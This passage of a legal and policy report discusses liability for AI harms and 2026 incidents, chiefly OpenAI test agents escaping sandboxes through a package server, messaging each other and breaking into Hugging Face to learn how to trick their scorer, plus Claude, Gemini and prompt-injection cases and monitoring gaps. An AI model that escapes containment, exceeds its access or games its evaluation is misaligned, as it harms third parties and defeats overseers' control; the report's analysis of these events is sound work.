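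The customers face another obstacle if they have lost only money. English courts generally allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss only when the defendant took on a responsibility towards the claimant. A developer that has never heard of the bank's customers can easily deny that it took on any such responsibility.

The taskforce's treatment of criminals and autonomous systems is harder to apply to the leak. The taskforce compares a developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers may stab people but usually isn't liable when they do, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. An AI developer or deployer may still be liable if the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the company should have prevented the misuse and didn't.

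When an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, the taskforce reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. According to Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), this view draws on an analogy with children. A child's deliberate act usually doesn't break the chain of causation, so an adult can be responsible for it.

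Prompt injection belongs to both categories, because a criminal wrote the email and the agent acted on it. The child seems the better comparison, because a stranger can talk a child into opening the front door but can't make a knife attack its owner by writing on the food it is cutting. The integrator and the bank had an easy way to prevent the leak, so they would probably fall within the exception even under the knife comparison. The developer has a better chance of blaming the criminal. A&O Shearman doubts that the knife comparison is as strong as the taskforce suggests, since misuse of an AI model can do far more widespread damage.

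English courts can also draw conclusions against a company that failed to keep the logs that would have explained what happened. In some cases where science couldn't show whose carelessness caused an illness, they have held a defendant liable for materially increasing the risk. They haven't extended this rule beyond personal injury, but it would suit a leak that any of several precautions might have stopped.

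The taskforce also thinks that a software company is more likely to owe its users a duty of care if it has already sent out safety updates. A cautious lawyer could read this as a reason not to send any, but A&O Shearman thinks the risk of being found careless for *not* updating will probably outweigh that concern. The EU's directive avoids the problem by making companies liable for missing updates whether or not they sent any before.

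### Duty, attackers and financial loss in the United States

American negligence law varies by state, but a claimant generally has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. California starts from the broad rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, which the state legislature's analysis of a recent AI bill restates.

To establish causation, a plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness and that it was a reasonably foreseeable kind of result. The second part is harder to show when there is an attacker, because the defendant can argue that the crime was an intervening cause that ended its responsibility. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, that argument fails when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct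 careless. For example, a guard who leaves a warehouse door open cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the thief who walks in.

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to stolen data in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Thieves had taken the personal details of about 62,000 current and former employees from the computers of UPMC, a hospital group, and used some of the data to file false tax returns. The court held that UPMC had a duty to protect the data it had collected, and that the criminals' involvement did not remove that duty.

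The employees also had to overcome the economic loss rule, which often bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. Courts use it partly to keep contract disputes out of negligence law and partly to stop one accident from producing an unlimited number of claims. The Pennsylvania court allowed the claim because the duty to protect the data didn't come from a contract.

Other courts have been stricter. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), hackers stole card details from a supermarket chain, and the banks that issued the cards sued to recover the cost of replacing them and refunding fraud. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the banks and the supermarket belonged to a card network whose contracts already dealt with such losses, and the court refused to add to those contracts. A bank that sues a model developer over its own costs could easily get the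 same result.

Customers in California have a simpler option. A state privacy statute lets them claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving financial loss, when certain unencrypted personal data leaks because a business lacked reasonable security. Like Europe's privacy law, the statute applies mainly to the business that held the data, so it is easier to use against the bank than against the developer.

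### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". In announcing the law, the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, described it as a simple guardrail that will last as the technology changes.

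The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The bank could argue that a criminal caused the leak, and the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen how the bank would use its model. Neither argument relies on the agent's autonomy. The law doesn't set how the three companies divide the loss, since it applies to all of them in the same way.

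Foreseeability will matter most in cases without an attacker. If an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, its developer can't use the agent's own choice as a defence, but the developer can argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable. Each publicised incident weakens that argument for later defendants.

### Three disputes about what an AI system told people

Courts have already had to decide whether companies are responsible for AI systems that deal with the public. Three disputes come up often, but none involved an attack.

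In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on a chatbot's false statement that bereavement discounts could be claimed after travel. The airline refused to pay. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot, as for the rest of its website. The case concerned the company that used the chatbot, so the tribunal didn't have to consider the liability of its maker.

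In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used it. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning it acted on their behalf, because they had handed over part of the hiring decision. The ruling didn't decide whether any discrimination took place, but it suggests that a supplier can be directly liable when its customers delegate a decision to its software.

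In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. According to Schneier, Google argued that users could check the answers, and the court replied that the summaries were an expression of the company's own business. Google both makes the AI system and publishes its output, so the court didn't have to choose between the maker and a separate company using the system.

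The UK taskforce would probably agree with the result in *Moffatt*. It expects courts to hold a business to what its chatbot tells customers if the business presents the chatbot as speaking for it, and it doubts that the model's developer is making any statement. The disputes are less useful for deciding who is liable for the leak. If a stranger's hidden instructions made the bank's chatbot give a customer false payment details, the bank could argue that a criminal had chosen the words, and none of the three courts had to deal with that argument.

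### What the bank can recover from its suppliers

If the bank has paid its customers and wants to recover the money from the integrator, its claim depends mainly on their contract. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) predicts that a developer will try to exclude liability for how a customer uses its model, and to make the deployer responsible for testing, implementation and continued oversight. The bank may therefore have agreed to do the checks whose absence caused the leak.

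A contract may also cap what a supplier has to pay, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. It may include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another company's losses from a particular kind of claim. The best-known indemnities in the AI industry concern copyright. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI both promised to defend business customers against claims that the output of their AI products infringes copyright. Those promises don't cover a bank's losses if its AI agent sends out customers' records.

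Liability caps can leave the bank with most of a loss. Suppose the bank pays the integrator €120,000 a year, the integrator pays the developer €30,000 a year for the bank's use of the model, and each contract caps liability at one year's fees. If the bank has paid €2 million in compensation, it recovers €120,000 from the integrator and bears the other €1.88 million, even if everyone agrees that both suppliers were at fault. The integrator recovers €30,000 from the developer, so the developer bears 1.5% of the loss.

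This almost removes the developer's reason to take the precaution in the earlier example, which cost €8,000 a year. If the bank has already limited the agent's access, the precaution lowers the chance of a leak by one percentage point. With a €30,000 cap, that saves the developer €300 a year in expected payments. Even if a court chose the right rule for dividing liability, the contracts could undo its effect on the developer.

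A&O Shearman calls companies like the integrator the "squeezed middle" because they may owe their customers more than they can recover from the developer. If the contract between the bank and the integrator had no liability cap, the integrator would bear €1.97 million of the €2 million loss. That could bankrupt a small software company, which would again leave the bank with most of the loss.

Software contracts often set a separate, higher liability cap for data breaches, and a large bank may be able to negotiate one with the integrator if it is an important customer. The integrator has less bargaining power with the developer because it has few developers to choose from. English courts can also strike out some unreasonable terms, though they are less inclined to do so for a bank with its own lawyers than for a consumer.

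Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, the bank remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations when it uses an outside technology supplier, whatever their contract says. It can ask the integrator to pay for a failure, but it can't defend itself to its supervisor by saying that security was the integrator's job.

### People who never signed the contract

The bank's customers have no contract with the integrator or the developer, so the developer's liability cap doesn't limit what a customer can claim from the developer directly. The Product Liability Directive explicitly bars contracts from limiting a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If an agent destroys a customer's private photos and both suppliers are liable, the customer can collect the full amount from either.

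The supplier that paid can then try to recover some of the money from the other, and their contract matters again. The directive lets small software companies agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that the manufacturer won't ask them to contribute. This could protect a start-up that makes one of the agent's tools, but the leading model developers are far too big to qualify.

Contracts can still affect outsiders indirectly. Suppose the developer's terms prohibit integrators from connecting the model to financial records without an independent permission check. That term doesn't bind the integrator's customers, but in a negligence claim the developer can use it to argue that it took reasonable care, or that it couldn't have foreseen the integrator's carelessness. The argument would be less convincing if the developer also advertised its model to banks.

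Businesses outside the chain have the fewest options. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test, and California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* applies the UK taskforce's statement to the break-in and predicts that judges will consider duty, foreseeability, causation and reasonable care, even if the agent acted on its own. A company attacked this way would have no contract covering the test, and it couldn't use the Product Liability Directive because only individuals can claim under it. In Europe, it would have to prove negligence under national law, without the presumptions in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive.

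## Who was held to account for the AI security incidents of 2026?

Hardly anyone has been held to account so far. California has sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, but no court has ruled yet. Two other incidents, a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and an intrusion into Anthropic's business systems, have mostly led to arguments about what the victims should have done better.

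These three cases drew a lot of attention, so they are a poor guide to how often such failures happen or who is usually at fault. The research organisation METR has logged 44 cases of agents from leading AI companies defying their users, escaping from tests or inventing results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

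What happened at Hugging Face in July matches Hilbert's earlier example of damage without an attacker, except that hundreds of agents took part. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

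Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the agents could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own computers. They used Artifactory to leave each other messages, and they exploited previously unknown flaws to connect to the internet through it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' login credentials publicly visible online and shared them with the others. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded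 four private code repositories.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many already had the answers, but they believed the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for that, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

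### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. According to Dubach, it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It made the attack public three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know whose model was behind it.

Hugging Face's staff had first tried to analyse the attack on the company with leading commercial models. These models had safety filters of the kind that OpenAI had switched off for its test. The filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff had to use GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on the company's own computers instead.

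On 17 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security team to agents that had broken into the company's own research systems. On 20 July, the two companies compared the credentials they had found and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

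OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, found that the agents had gained administrator access, and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July. The people leading the response had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another.

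Whether OpenAI was careless depends partly on its monitoring. It already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on most of its internal coding agents but not on these hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under the Hand formula, it is hard to argue that extending the system to the tests would have been too burdensome. However, the estimate is for the version in use in August, after OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so the July version might have done worse.

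OpenAI's blog post says that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. The technical report published the same day says "could have". The difference may matter to a court, since "should have" comes closer to admitting fault.

OpenAI was almost certainly the least-cost avoider, because it chose the test, removed the safeguards and could have stopped the run at any time. Other parties could have made the attack harder. JFrog's software and Hugging Face's dataset processing had flaws, and some users had left their credentials where anyone could find them. But none of these parties knew that OpenAI was running hundreds of agents that were good at hacking and had no filters. OpenAI was also the developer, integrator and deployer, so there is no other company in that chain to share the blame.

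### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page one the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period excluded the warning signs in May and June and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI.

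Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reprinted. They took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did and why, but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another one. OpenAI could ask for redactions, but the investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR (2026) adds that they edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication.

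The outside report is therefore good evidence about the agents' motives, but it doesn't confirm that OpenAI's monitors would have caught the attack. It also doesn't settle whether OpenAI was careless, which would matter most to a court.

Readers who commented on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* were divided. One argued that nobody should call the report independent because OpenAI controlled access and redactions. Another thought it was still much better than having only the company's account. The comments also mention that the investigators could not run the main model involved and relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to read the agents' records. One AI summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data.

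Hugging Face's chief executive also asked for more openness, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A coalition of state attorneys general then demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but the model was for internal use only. Which laws apply to a model can depend on whether it was on the market.

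### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He announced an investigation of the company in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November.

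OpenAI has published most of the basic facts of the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* adds three allegations, all still unproven. It claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. It also claims that the company misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure testing, and that it obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

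According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. How serious these incidents were depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, which could range from an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website to one breaking into another company.

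OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company's statement, in which it said it had published detailed reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office, which contradicts the claim of obstruction. A judge can examine that dispute by comparing the subpoenas with OpenAI's answers, without knowing anything about AI.

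*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." California's AB 316 already stops defendants from arguing that their AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI has not publicly relied on that argument, but it calls the agents' actions "unintended". It could still argue that the actions were unforeseeable, though its own warning signs from May and June make that harder.

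### Why the state used general law

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, fits this case badly. A developer normally has to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face. The law also requires reports when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, but that doesn't clearly cover agents cheating on a test.

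The two laws named at the top of the complaint are much older and broader. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To win its deception claim, the state must show that OpenAI's statements about its testing were likely to mislead the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer lost money.

This is a sensible choice for an office staffed mainly by lawyers, because the state can compare what OpenAI promised with what its records show it did. If OpenAI said it monitored its tests constantly and its own report says the monitors weren't running during this one, the state doesn't need to prove how good a monitor should be. But the court will have to look closely at the wording, because a company can truthfully say that it monitors many of its training runs while leaving some evaluations unmonitored.

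The public nuisance claim is harder to prove. California courts require a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court applied this standard to companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed one company and that it has since changed how it tests models. The state answers that the danger continues and extends to anything connected to the internet. It alleges similar attacks on code databases, information websites and foreign government databases holding health information.

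The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, and return any money it obtained improperly and any profits from the practices. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count violations differently in deception cases. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, counting each of its misleading communications about medical implants as a separate violation.

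Even if the state wins its case, none of these penalties would go to Hugging Face, which had to investigate the intrusion, rebuild the affected computers and replace its credentials. OpenAI's August post lists many changes to its own systems but no compensation for the company its agents attacked. Xinhua reports that the agents also accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers.

### The same failure at other laboratories

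OpenAI was not the only company to have such an incident, as it said itself. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic started checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, one model got into a live database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real computers, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

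*Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents in six of them. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was wrong because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to find and exploit flaws to get out.

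Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported it in September. In *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, Uren (2026) includes Meta among the companies with similar incidents, and considers them foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that AI companies should be liable for what they build.

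Google's incident came before the attack on Hugging Face, but it wasn't public, so OpenAI couldn't have learned from it. The strongest evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the July incident is what it had seen in its own systems. After the disclosures of July and August, any developer that runs a hacking test without checking the test's containment will find it much harder to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the result.

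An incident also occurred at a public body with plenty of technical expertise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The Institute's testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions during the testing. Expertise helps a supervisor judge a company's tests, but a supervisor that runs its own tests can also cause harm.

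It isn't clear how much the European Commission can do about such incidents. The AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not apply to the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, but Greenblatt estimates it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. For models on the market, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, but it can't order compensation for a victim.

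### Binance and its own AI tool

In late October, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November). According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

The tool belonged to Binance. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), security executive Ori Segal said this was the only new element, because the other steps needed no AI. On that view, the case resembles the one involving the bank's email agent. A criminal takes control of a tool that already has access to something valuable, and the company that chose the tool's permissions is best placed to limit the damage.

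A model developer might share responsibility if a weakness in its model let the attackers hijack the tool. If they stole an employee's password and gave the tool ordinary commands, even a model fully resistant to prompt injection would have followed them. If they used prompt injection, better training by the developer might have helped prevent the attack, but Binance would still have to explain why one tool could help thieves reach so much money.

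The thieves are most clearly at fault, but no court is likely to make them pay. The Associated Press reported on 12 November that, according to the FBI, the United States had seized $1.2 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency, about a fifth of the original loss. Unless investigators recover more, Binance, its customers or any insurers and suppliers that have to contribute will bear the rest.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

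The intrusion at Anthropic was different because the attackers identified themselves. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral says it followed research standards. Both companies have a commercial interest in how serious the intrusion looks.

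Anthropic was in the position of an ordinary business customer, even though it develops some of the world's most capable models. Whether its software supplier was at fault depends on whether the weakness was in the software or in how Anthropic had set it up. Cathedral carried out the intrusion and could have chosen not to, but a criminal might have found the same route and told nobody.

Anthropic had already had a security problem involving a contractor in April. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members of a private online forum were using its restricted Mythos model, which they had accessed with the credentials of a member who worked for the contractor. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. A developer that gives a contractor access to a model can lose control of who uses it, even if it guards the weights well.

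### Where responsibility fell

| | Hugging Face | Binance | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI system was | The cause of the attack | The victim's tool, hijacked by thieves | The attackers' tool |
| Who could have prevented it | Mainly OpenAI; JFrog and Hugging Face could have made it harder | Binance, and possibly suppliers of the tool | Anthropic, its software supplier and Cathedral |
| Who found or investigated it | Hugging Face found it; OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research and California investigated | Binance and the FBI investigated | Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic confirmed part of its account |
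| Legal action or money recovered | California's suit against OpenAI is pending | The United States has seized $1.2 billion | Neither company has announced a payment |

The companies involved supplied most of the evidence in all three cases. California had the power to demand more from OpenAI, but says it received very little. For the Anthropic intrusion, the public has two competing accounts and no independent finding about which is right.

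None of the three cases shows how a court would divide a loss between a developer and a separate deployer. OpenAI filled both roles, Binance was attacked through its own tool, and Anthropic was using another company's software as a customer. Anthropic's test incidents come closer, because it supplied models without their usual safeguards and another company left the test environment open to the internet. The three organisations whose systems Claude entered could reasonably blame either company. To work out how much each contributed, they would need the contract between the two companies, the test environment's settings and the records of six test runs, all of which belong to the companies they would be suing.

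## How much technical expertise do regulators lack, and what follows from it?

Britain's AI Security Institute probably has the strongest team of any government body that tests AI models, but it has no power over the companies that make them. The European Commission's AI Office does have that power, and about 70 people work in its two units that enforce the AI Act. The American testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director.

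More staff would let these bodies check many claims they now have to take on trust, including how easily a model can be manipulated by instructions like those in the bank's email. But they still could not verify some claims, such as that a model has no hidden objective, because nobody knows how to prove this by testing. It is harder to say how much the shortage has weakened enforcement so far, partly because the AI Office got its full powers only in August 2026.

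### What it takes to check a claim

Suppose the developer of the bank's model tells a regulator that fewer than 1% of prompt injections succeed against it. To check this, the regulator needs people who would notice that the company never tried revising its failed attacks. It needs access to the model and, for some questions, to the numbers inside it. It also needs a test that measures the right thing, and money, because running hundreds of attempts in each of a hundred scenarios takes a lot of computing power. If the result is bad, the regulator needs enough independence to publish it even when the company or the government would rather it didn't.

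Having plenty of one of these rarely makes up for lacking another. Good testers can do little without access to the model, and a legal right to see source code doesn't help a regulator whose staff can't read it.

### How many people work at the AI Office?

In the last week of July 2026, published figures for the AI Office's staff ranged from 34 to 145, mainly because people were counting different things. The highest figure comes from a Commission official quoted by Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, and covers all six of the Office's teams. Two of those teams do most of the enforcement. The official put the regulation and compliance team at 34 people and the AI safety team at 38, which makes 72, while Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the two together. *EU AI Act enforcement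 starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

The numbers differ slightly even for the safety unit alone. Before the new powers took effect, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that she also said most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Staff turnover or a different way of counting temporary staff could explain this small gap.

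The EU AI Office has grown much more slowly than the Commission first suggested. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that it would have more than 140 staff when it started work in June 2024. Six months later, the German MEP Axel Voss counted far fewer. His *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) called the Office "massively understaffed" and asked for more than 200 people to implement the Act. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* shows that it was still short of 140 in the autumn of 2025, so it did not reach its planned starting size until 2026.

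Some of the planned growth is also less certain than it sounds. Fortune (2026) described 38 additional staff as an expansion already under way, but according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed those posts, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. If the Commission gets and fills them all, the two enforcement units will have about 110 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

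| Date | What the figure covers | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Whole office, as announced | More than 140 | Law Society of Ireland |
| December 2024 | Whole office | About 85, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | Whole office | More than 125 | Transformer |
| July 2026 | Whole office | 145 | Soares |
| July 2026 | Regulation and compliance unit | 34 | Soares |
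| July 2026 | AI safety unit | 36 or 38 | Stan; Soares |
| 2027 | Extra posts planned for the two units | About 40 | Politis |
| 2030 | Recommended minimum for supervising general-purpose models | 160 | Christoph |

The Office's work has grown too. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that in November 2025 the Office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a scheme for supervised trials of AI products. The Office took on most of that enforcement work on 27 July 2026, when it became solely responsible for systems that companies build on their own models, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The new posts will come in 2027 at the earliest.

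### Why hiring is slow

Money is the most obvious obstacle. In early 2024, the Commission told Euronews (2024) that the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027 contained no additional financing for the Office. Transformer found that the Office advertised jobs at between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. Tax on EU salaries is low, so this is good pay by the standards of most European employers, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars. The Commission's fixed pay scales leave it little room to offer more to an exceptional candidate.

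Recruitment is difficult for reasons besides pay. It takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, which rules out most of the world's specialists, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities among the 27 member states. Many qualified Europeans have moved to the United States or prefer to live in a city with more AI companies than Brussels.

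The EU AI Office's search for a lead scientific adviser illustrates how slow hiring can be. The Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the post was still empty more than 100 days after the Office was set up. Applications closed in December 2024, and about 19 months later, in July 2026, the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

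Britain's AI Security Institute had far less trouble hiring. Within three months of its founding, it had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations. By August 2025, it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Transformer reports that the institute can pay more than usual civil service rates, accepts applicants of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs and avoided much of the normal government procedure. It also started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

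The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, because it has a law to administer, with well over 100 separate tasks, while the British institute can spend its time studying advanced models. But it does suggest that a government can hire technical experts if it changes its own rules. The AI Office's safety unit has also recruited some from Google, Oxford and the British institute.

### Outside experts and the first questions

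The Office can also draw on outside experts. In June 2026, the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) lists systemic risks and methods for evaluating models among their subjects. The panel can alert the Office to a systemic risk from a model. An alert gives the Office grounds to evaluate the model, and the Office can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.

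The sixty experts outnumber the safety unit of 38, but they are advisers, and most presumably have other jobs. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* noted at the end of July that they had recently held their first meeting. Christoph thinks there are even fewer independent people qualified to assess the leading models than there are staff at the Office.

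Access is the one component the AI Office now has plenty of, at least on paper. Before August 2026, access depended on companies' goodwill. Anthropic, for example, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Since 2 August, the Office has been able to order companies to hand over documents, open their models to evaluation or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

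On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the questions, which cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

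A small staff can ask these questions and check some of the answers. If OpenAI reports a different number of incidents to Brussels than California says it received, an official with no technical training can ask why. Answers about changes are harder to check. A company can truthfully say that it has improved its monitoring, but the Office would have to run the monitor against a misbehaving agent to find out how much the improvement helps.

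In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations made a similar complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. They wrote that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example by checking test results and how much computing power a company has used.

### The American testing centre

In the United States, the shortage extends to money, leadership and possibly independence. The federal government's testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

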